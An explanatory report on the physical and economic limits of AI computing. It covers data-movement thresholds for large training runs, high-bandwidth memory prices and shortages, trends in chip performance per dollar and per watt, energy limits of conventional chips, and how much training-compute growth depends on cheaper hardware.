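Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled how these losses grow with the size of a training run. They simulated three-month runs on H100s, searching for the best way to divide each run among the GPUs. In their simulations, utilization starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 operations, and beyond about 2 × 10^31, no number of GPUs could finish within three months.

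The lower threshold comes from bandwidth. A larger cluster gives each GPU a smaller piece of each matrix, and multiplying small matrices requires moving more data per operation. For 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs square matrices at least about 900 numbers wide to fully use its arithmetic units. Past the threshold, total output grows only as the number of GPUs to the power 0.67 to 0.75.

The upper limit comes from delay, and it follows from a short calculation:

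1. A model with 100 layers needs two matrix multiplications per layer going forward and two going back. They have to happen in order.
2. Starting a multiplication and exchanging the result takes at least about 9 microseconds, however many GPUs share the work. A training step therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
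4. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which allows about 4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Developers could put more tokens in each step, but with diminishing returns. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, and at some point the estimate is good enough. The paper uses this formula:

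progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two-thirds, so each step makes a third more progress but uses twice the computing.

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach the lower threshold in about three years. The upper limit matters less because developers would probably run out of money before reaching it. At the 2024 H100 rental price of $3.50 an hour, a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars.

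The thresholds are rough because they depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and the number of layers, and little research exists on how either should grow. The simulation is also optimistic in assuming that GPUs never fail. It puts the A100's threshold for ordinary models at 3 × 10^28, slightly above that of the newer H100, which calculates faster and so runs short of data sooner.

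### What could relieve the bottleneck

The same simulation estimates how much better networks and larger batches would help. "Dense" models use all of their parameters for every token.

| Change to H100 clusters | Size at which utilization falls, dense models (operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10^29 |
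| Both | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch sizes growing much faster with training compute | 3 × 10^33 |

Linking every GPU at full speed would raise the threshold 20-fold. Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets move in this direction by letting developers use tensor parallelism across 72 chips instead of eight. But the simulation puts no limit on group size, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a group of 72 provides.

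Larger batches could bring the largest gain, but that gain is also the least certain. In the main scenario, a millionfold increase in training compute raises the best batch size tenfold. The last row is instead based on an increase of about a hundredfold, taken from a DeepSeek result, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

Optical links could connect larger groups of chips, because fast electrical signals fade after a few meters of copper cable. They could also save power. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that switches with optics built into the chip package were 3.5 times as power-efficient as those with separate optical modules. That claim covers only the network's power use and doesn't show that training is faster. Signals would still be delayed, because light takes half a microsecond to travel 100 meters through glass fiber, and switches add more delay.

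Memory bandwidth matters most for generating text. A stack of HBM delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013, and Ma and Patterson list 2,048 for HBM4, the 2026 generation. The latest increase came from doubling the number of connections rather than making each one faster. The stacks sit along the edge of the processor, so the limit on edge length that Markov described also limits how many can fit.

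Placing memory on top of the processor would avoid that limit. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a design in which memory chips stand on edge above the processor, with gaps for cooling. The design would generate text 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast as one with HBM beside the processor, but only with finer connections than anyone has demonstrated. With today's connections, it would deliver 2.6 terabytes per second, compared with 8.9 for ordinary HBM.

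Ma and Patterson also suggest stacking flash memory in the same way as HBM. A flash stack would hold about ten times as much as an HBM stack and deliver data at a similar rate, but each read would take microseconds to begin and frequent writing would wear it out. It could therefore store a model's weights, which don't change while the model runs, but not the key-value cache.

Developers can also use spare arithmetic capacity to save memory. During training, a GPU normally stores the results of each layer for later use. Gholami and colleagues cite work on discarding many of these results and recalculating them when needed, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five but requires 20% more arithmetic.

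### What memory costs

Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated component costs for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor silicon | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other | 15% | 10% |

HBM's share of component costs in late 2025 could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every estimate is off in the least favorable direction. These costs are for the chip alone and exclude servers, networks and buildings. Even so, they show that there is a limit to how much Moore's Law can lower the price of AI chips. Free processor silicon would cut component costs by only about 13%, while doubling HBM prices would raise them by 63%.

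HBM was getting more expensive before the current shortage. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of both capacity and bandwidth rose by 35%, according to Ma and Patterson. They attribute this to the difficulty of making taller stacks and denser memory chips. The price of ordinary DRAM capacity fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025, but DRAM density is improving more slowly than it used to. A fourfold increase once took three to six years, and the one that began in 2014 will take more than ten.

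Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited AI chip production until early 2025, when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM made that year. In October 2026, SK hynix, one of three large producers, said its output was effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could ship. Faisal's *AI Ate the Memory Market* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027.

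The price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, according to a Korea Economic Daily report cited in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). Park (2026), of the Korean outlet iNews24, gives similar figures from the investment bank Cantor of $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. At Nvidia's price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin GPU would cost about $9,200, up from about $4,800 at $600 a stack.

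The memory shortage is also changing GPU design. Park reports that Nvidia prefers stacks of eight memory chips to stacks of 12 for its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, because it could not otherwise get enough memory for about 15 million GPUs. Smaller stacks leave less room for key-value caches, so each GPU can serve fewer long conversations at once.

Despite the shortage, the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. Most of that growth comes from buying more chips, which makes the price of memory more important. Some of the price increase may be temporary. SK hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so new factories could lower prices considerably. But new factories would not make tall stacks easier to build, and Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long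 run.

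## How much computing a dollar and a watt buy

AI chips have become more expensive, but their performance has grown faster than their price. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak performance each year after adjusting for inflation, a doubling every 1.7 years. Other records show slower progress, mostly because they measure different arithmetic or different chips. Performance per watt has improved at a similar pace, but physics limits how efficient conventional chips can become.

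### The record since 2023

Epoch AI compares chips that work at different precisions by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a score of about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score.

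For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined score of all the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

price-performance = total score of chips sold ÷ total spending

A very cost-effective chip that few people buy hardly changes the result. The data cover 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1.

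| Quarter | Share of spending on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, most of the switch was over, and growth slowed to about 2.5% for the quarter.

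The 90% confidence interval for the yearly rate is 36% to 66%, based on how far the 12 quarters scatter around a steady trend. But those quarters include only one change of chip generation, so the interval is a poor guide to the next generation. The estimate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

Trade policy also lowered the average. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US export rules for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and almost none by the end of the year. Without it, the average in early 2025 would have been about 9% higher.

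The advantage of the newest Blackwell chip, the GB300, over the GB200 comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200 gets the same score at 4, 8 and 16 bits, while the GB300's 4-bit score is 1.5 times its 16-bit score. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 at 4 bits but about 12% less at 16 bits.

### Peak speed and purchase price

The scores come from specification sheets and measure only peak speed. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, or 1.6 times the H100's price in 2025. The gain per dollar depends on which resource the buyer needs:

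| Resource | GB300 compared with H100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the best precision | 3.8× | 2.3× |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 1.5× |

A company that generates text for users may therefore gain much less than the headline rate, because memory usually limits the speed of that work. Training can also fall short, as in the Beam training run, where each B300 did only about 1.2 times as much useful work as an H100. At 1.6 times the price, a B300 would do about a quarter less useful work per dollar, although Beam's design holds down utilization. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for comparing chips on inference that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

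Sellers' margins distort comparisons between different companies' chips. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale where the H100 scores 1, which makes it look 2.5 times as cost-effective as a GB300. But Google designs the chip itself and gets it from manufacturing partners at close to cost, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. An outside customer would probably pay Google much more for a TPU than Google pays its partners.

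A seller can also improve a chip's price-performance by cutting its price. The H100's score per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which accounts for a 15% gain. Inflation accounts for the rest, because it reduces the real value of a fixed dollar price. Most AI chips have no official list price, so these estimates are based on reported deals and executives' statements.

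Epoch AI prices the chip alone, without the server, network or building. Including those costs could increase the measured gain. If the other equipment cost $20,000 per chip for both, the GB300 would deliver 2.8 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, instead of 2.3 times, because buyers would need fewer chips, and therefore less other equipment, for the same computing. The gain would be smaller if newer chips need more expensive cooling and networks.

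### Why other records show slower progress

Older studies mostly measured 32-bit arithmetic done outside the Tensor Cores, a kind of arithmetic that most AI work no longer uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit performance, to keep old and new chips comparable.

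| Source | What it measures | Period | Years to double per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold | Score adjusted for precision | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues (implied) | 16-bit, Nvidia data-center GPUs | to 2025 | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues (implied) | 32-bit, Nvidia data-center GPUs | mid-2000s to 2025 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit, GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.1 |
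| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit, best GPU per dollar each month | 2006–2021 | 3.0 |

The two rows for Del Sozzo and colleagues combine separate trends. They found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years. Growth in price offsets part of the growth in performance:

1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.50 doublings per year

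Computing performance per dollar has doubled every two years. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years, but by the same calculation, bandwidth per dollar doubled only about every ten. For 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, performance per dollar took between 3.5 and 15 years to double. Nvidia has given 64-bit arithmetic lower priority, so buyers who need it have benefited least from the improvements made for AI.

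Even at a single precision, the estimate can depend on the method. The 2022 study quotes earlier estimates by Bergal of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.8 for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition, the last based on only nine data points. The 2022 study found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends, but it left out Tensor Cores. One author later acknowledged, in a comment on *Trends in GPU price-performance*, that readers without a background in machine learning may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

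Studies that include many rarely used chips tend to find slower progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this is one reason some estimates of growth in 16-bit performance are 26 to 37 percentage points a year below theirs. They also criticize Huang's law, the claim that GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years. Its supporters compare chips at ever lower precision, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

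The growth rate also depends on the period. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used the same 470 GPUs but allowed the trend to change in 2015. Performance per dollar grew about 39% a year before then and 21% afterward. The paper gives the second rate as about 8% because it reports changes in base-10 logarithms. For ordinary processors, average growth across four benchmarks fell to about 3% a year after 2015.

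### Whether price-performance peaked around 2018

Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 looked plausible given data from the time. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* reported that the lowest price of 32-bit performance had not fallen since 2017. It also noted that a similar pause between 2009 and 2011 had ended.

Epoch AI's data contradict the claim for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 has 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's 2016 P100, with roughly 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price in real terms. That gain over nine years equals 49% a year, the same as the recent trend. For 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is about 25-fold, or 43% a year.

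Measuring from the P100 makes the gains look larger, however, because it came before Tensor Cores. By 2020 the A100 offered about ten times as much performance per dollar as the P100, and the GB300 offers only 3.7 times as much as the A100. At 16 bits, the gain from the A100 to the GB300 is a factor of 2.4, or about 19% a year.

A fairer test starts with the V100 of 2017, Nvidia's first chip with Tensor Cores and its main data-center GPU in 2018. The table compares it with the B300 generation, using the P100's price for the V100. The V100 likely cost more, since prices have generally risen, in which case the gains per dollar are larger than shown.

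| Measure | Gain in performance since the V100 | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 9× | 1.6× | 6% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 18× | 3.3× | 16% |
| Score at the best precision | 30× | 5.5× | 24% |

The claim that 16-bit performance per dollar peaked with the V100 is wrong as stated, because it would require the V100 to have cost less than a third as much as the P100 it replaced, which is very unlikely. But price-performance has grown much more slowly since Tensor Cores were introduced than it did at their introduction, especially for buyers who can't use lower precision. Memory bandwidth per dollar comes closest to the stagnation Dettmers describes.

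### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated on November 5, still gives the rate as 49% a year, but the underlying sales figures end in 2025, so they do not show that the trend continued. For the trend to hold, the average at the end of 2026 would have to be about 3.5 times the H100's 2025 level. The GB300 reaches only 2.3 times that level, so either prices would have to fall or buyers would have to move much of their spending to Nvidia's Rubin chips or to cheaper alternatives such as TPUs.

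If Rubin reaches buyers in volume a year and a half after the GB300, it must offer 1.8 times the GB300's performance per dollar to stay on trend. With 2.3 times the GB300's 4-bit speed, it could do so at up to about 1.3 times the price, or $54,000, which is $12,000 more than the GB300. The expected rise in HBM prices would use up more than a third of that difference.

Rental prices show little sign that computing got cheaper during most of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour across 36 listings, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had used a price of $3.50 an hour in late 2024. These prices come from different sources, but they suggest that the H100's advertised rent hardly fell in two years, although much better chips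 had become available.

Such rents are far above the cost of the chip. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years costs about 75 cents an hour, including electricity. Owners also have to pay for servers, networks, buildings and idle time, but a rent of $2.74 an hour probably reflects a shortage as well. When computing is scarce, chip owners can keep much of the benefit of better hardware.

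The shortage may be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Lower rental rates would help developers immediately, but a drop caused by weak demand would not mean the technology was improving faster.

### How earlier forecasts did

Concern about a slowdown in price-performance is not new. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that recent data put the figure nearer twelve. Conflicting price and performance data made her cautious about the result. Applied to the nine years between the P100 and the GB300, the two rates give very different gains:

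| Rate | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| Ten times cheaper every 4 years | 178× |
| Actual gain, P100 to GB300, best precision | 37× |
| Actual gain, P100 to GB300, 16 bits | 25× |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 12× |
| Ten times cheaper every 12 years | 5.6× |

AI hardware improved much faster than the slow rate, largely because of Tensor Cores and lower precision, but it never returned to the old pace. The old pace was also for general-purpose computing, so programs of every kind got faster.

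The doubling time of 2.5 years comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated when AI developers could afford as much computing as human-level AI might need. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double at this rate around 2025, faster than the doubling every three to four years that she estimated for 2008 to 2018. This is a fourfold gain over five years, close to the 3.7-fold gain from the A100 to the GB300. The assumed growth was about right for Nvidia's leading chips, but too low for the average purchase since 2023.

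Cotra expected computing prices to level off after a millionfold fall from 2020 levels, or about 20 doublings in the computing a dollar buys. Those doublings would take 50 years at her rate and 34 years at the recent one, so it is too early to test that forecast.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast when GPUs would stop improving. In their model for Epoch AI, based on data on 1,948 GPUs, transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all progress. In the forecast, transistors shrink at their historical rate until they reach a limit of about 0.7 to 3 nanometers, with a median date of 2030. Designers then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each, until that also stops working around 2033. Performance reaches its ceiling of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s between 2027 and 2035.

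The forecast's deadline has not yet arrived, but the forecast is already limited as a guide to AI because it covers 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out Tensor Cores. Those did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the A100 two years before the forecast appeared. On the B300 they do 2,250 trillion, more than twice the forecast's highest ceiling. These figures are for different arithmetic, so they don't refute the forecast, but they show that GPUs could become much more useful for AI without much progress on the measure it tracked.

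The model uses process node names to approximate transistor size, so the names could reach 0.7 nanometers on schedule while real transistors remained much larger. The forecast also assumes that shrinking continues at the pace of the previous 15 years, but density growth has since slowed. Slower shrinking would delay the ceiling without raising it. Stacked transistors could raise it, but the model does not include them.

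The forecast overstates how many operations a dollar buys. It converts the ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. A GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 10^22 operations in three years, or about 95 million seconds. The number per dollar is that total divided by the GPU's price, which is thousands of dollars for a data-center chip.

### Computing per watt

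In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of calculations a computer could do per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend as regular as Moore's Law. At that rate, a battery-powered device needs about 1/80 of the energy to do the same work ten years later. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which gives only a 14-fold gain per decade. The main cause was the end of Dennard scaling.

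AI chips have improved faster than that. Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the 16-bit performance per watt of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles about every two years. The H100 reaches about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA accelerator reaches up to 2.1 trillion. As with performance per dollar, performance per watt improves more slowly for 32-bit arithmetic. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch AI's 2023 estimates of the 32-bit doubling time for performance per watt as 2.7 years for GPUs in general and 3.0 years for those used in machine learning.

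Nvidia's data-center GPUs have improved more in performance per watt than in performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the GPUs' power use doubled only every 15 years, while their prices doubled every five. Combined with the growth in 16-bit performance, this implies that performance per watt doubled about every 1.6 years, as fast as in Koomey's original law. Like the rate for performance per dollar, this rate includes the one-time gain from Tensor Cores.

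Electricity is still a small part of the cost of an AI chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000, compared with a purchase price of $30,000 in 2023. Performance per watt matters more to developers who can't get enough power for a data center, because it determines how many calculations they can do with the power they have.

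### The limit for conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient today's kind of chip could ever become. CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from pairs of transistors. The estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

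Leakage turned out to be small enough to ignore, provided that the voltage does not get too low.

The estimate of how many switches an operation takes is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation, so the minimum is about 30. Real chips also need circuits to control the work, so Ho and colleagues allow up to 3,000. They take the energy of a switch to be between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. Below this range, it would be hard to tell a stored 1 from a 0 reliably.

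Wires are harder to improve because their capacitance per length hardly changes as they shrink. It stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022. Ho and colleagues allow for it to fall by up to tenfold, and for the wire length per switch to fall from about 240 nanometers in current chips to between 12.5 and 190. They also allow for the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but complex circuits would make too many errors at that voltage.

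The middle of each range gives a sense of the result:

1. Switching takes 300 × 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, or about 5 × 10^-17 joules.
2. Charging 300 wires, each 49 nanometers long, at 0.24 volts takes about the same.
3. The total is about 10^-16 joules, so one joule pays for nearly 10^16 operations.

The full estimate draws thousands of combinations from the ranges instead of using only the middle values. It is lower, at 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, because in many combinations one of the two energy requirements is far above its middle value. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

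To compare this limit with an H100, Ho and colleagues convert it to 16-bit arithmetic. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so an operation on numbers four times as long takes 16 times the energy. The limit is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. That leaves 7.7 doublings:

| Rate of improvement | Years from the H100 to the limit | Year reached, counting from 2022 |
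|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.6 years (Nvidia's 16-bit trend) | 12 | 2034 |
| 40% a year (leading AI chips) | 16 | 2038 |
| Doubling every 2.6 years (Koomey's law since 2000) | 20 | 2042 |

If improvement continued at the current 40% a year, it would reach the limit about 12 years after the end of 2026, around 2038. Changing the limit by one standard deviation moves that date by almost five years, to 2033 or 2043. Progress would probably slow before then, as designers used up the easier savings.

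Dally's low-voltage test chip can be compared with the limit without converting between precisions, and the limit is only about 49 times the chip's 4-bit efficiency. A small test chip avoids much of the overhead of a complete accelerator, but this one shows that designers can get much closer to the limit than the H100 does if they accept lower speed.

Memory could stop progress sooner. The wires Ho and colleagues considered were mainly those inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules today, enough energy for more than 20,000 4-bit operations at the limit. Better arithmetic circuits would eventually save almost no energy unless reading memory also becomes far more efficient or chips reuse each number many thousands of times.

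### Landauer's limit and the price of electricity

The limit for conventional chips is much lower than the one set by basic physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. If a 4-bit operation erased 300 bits, one for each switch in the example above, Landauer's limit would allow about 10^18 operations per joule. That is around 250 times the limit for conventional chips, and if efficiency improved by 40% a year, going from that limit to Landauer's would take another 16 years.

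Much of the gap comes from the energy needed for reliability. Thermal noise would constantly flip a bit held by only Landauer's minimum energy, so a practical switch needs 10 to 100 times more. Wires account for most of the rest. Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information and recovers energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, but it would require very different circuits. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimate, along with optical chips and processors that calculate inside their memory.

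The energy limit also restricts how cheap computing can become. At the limit, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour buys about 10^22 16-bit operations. An H100 running at its peak for five years delivers about 5 × 10^18 per dollar spent on the chip and its electricity. Even if chips were free, computing could get only about 2,200 times cheaper, which would take about 19 years at the recent rate of price decline. Future chips might use 4-bit operations instead, which would raise this limit to about 36,000 times.

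Both figures are well below Cotra's forecast that prices would fall a millionfold before leveling off, although the starting points differ. A millionfold fall would probably require much cheaper electricity or a replacement for conventional chips.

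## How much AI progress depends on cheaper computing

Cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and rising spending accounts for most of the rest. If price-performance stopped improving for five years while spending kept rising, training compute would fall only about 15 months behind its current trend. But spending can't rise at its recent rate for many more years, and once it levels off, developers will depend mostly on better hardware for further growth.

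### Where the growth comes from

In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training grew about 3.5-fold a year, and chip price-performance grew 1.49-fold. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so these two factors explain essentially all of the growth. Because growth rates multiply, logarithms give the share of each:

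share from cheaper hardware = log 1.49 ÷ log 5 = 25%

The price-performance rate covers only the years since 2023. At 1.4-fold a year, the share would be 21%.

Training costs rise because developers use more chips and run them for longer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, more chips for two-fifths and longer training for a third.

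Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. The longer a run already is, the less an extra month adds to it in percentage terms, while a month's delay always brings about the same percentage improvement. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times. The two effects then balance at

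longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years

The longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, and Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster, or growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. If hardware stopped improving, developers would gain less by waiting to start a run, so the longest worthwhile run would rise to about 11 months, which would offset a little of the loss.

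### Five years without better hardware

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 3,125-fold in five years. Without hardware gains, the same growth in spending would increase it by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold, each year, and 426-fold in five years. Developers would then have 7.3 times less compute, a delay of 1.2 years at the normal fivefold growth rate.

The delay is always the number of years without hardware gains multiplied by hardware's share of the growth. It therefore depends heavily on how fast everything else is growing:

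| Growth in computing per year | Share from cheaper hardware | Delay after five years without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (leading training runs since 2020) | 25% | 1.2 years |
| 4.5× (a slightly lower estimate) | 27% | 1.3 years |
| 2.5× (AI chips sold worldwide) | 44% | 2.2 years |
| 1.49× (flat spending) | 100% | 5 years |

The rate of 4.5 is within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for leading models, and close to the 4.4-fold trend for all AI models since 2010. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the rate for chips sold. Worldwide, cheaper hardware already accounts for over two-fifths of the growth, because total spending on chips rises much more slowly than the cost of leading training runs.

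The price-performance trend is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36% to 66% a year. Across that range, the delay for leading training runs would be 1.0 to 1.6 years.

These figures also assume that spending wouldn't change if hardware stalled, but it could fall or rise. Developers might give up on larger models if each one cost much more than the last. But a chip would stay competitive for longer if nobody could buy a better one, which would make it a safer investment.

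If spending stayed flat while hardware kept improving, a yearly chip budget would buy 7.3 times as much computing power after five years. The total number of chips would also keep growing, because new purchases would add to old ones. Suppose a company's purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, and it then freezes its yearly spending. If no chips wear out, its total computing power would still rise about 13-fold in five years with better hardware, and fourfold without it. Growth in computing power would therefore slow gradually at first, even if spending stopped growing suddenly.

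### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, applies this reasoning to the largest training systems:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Computing power would then have risen about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.
2. The Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and the cost of the largest systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.
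3. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then.
4. When funding stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year.

Between 2022 and 2028, the largest systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful. At a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take over 22 years, until about 2050. It would take 19 years at Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold, and 42 years at 1.2-fold. Moore's Law matters far more in this scenario than it has in recent years.

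Nesov also expects developers to run out of text. Mixture-of-experts models need less computing to reach a given quality, but the most economical way to train them uses more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse one needs about 240 tokens for each parameter in use. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token,

tokens needed = √(40 × training compute)

Nesov expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations to be possible in 2026. That run would need 400 trillion tokens, and a 2028 run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion tokens, and developers can train a model on the same text about five times before repetition does noticeable harm. The next 2,000-fold increase in computing would therefore improve language models less than the last one, unless developers found other data or better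 methods.

One reader objected that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if spending grew more slowly. Nesov replied that removing all avoidable margins would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The same reader expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.2-fold. At the combined rate of 1.56-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase in computing would take about 17 years.

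Flat spending could also slow hardware progress itself. Chipmakers pay for research largely out of sales, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the research effort needed to keep density on its old trend doubled every ten years. If sales stopped growing, price-performance could improve by much less than 1.4-fold a year, which would make Nesov's forecast too optimistic.

The largest systems have so far exceeded the forecast for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, while Nesov expected about 1.1 million at Abilene. But the system projected for 2028 would equal about 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth at single sites may therefore slow before funding does, although developers can train one model across several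 sites.

### How long spending can grow

AI revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow soon unless AI transforms the economy.

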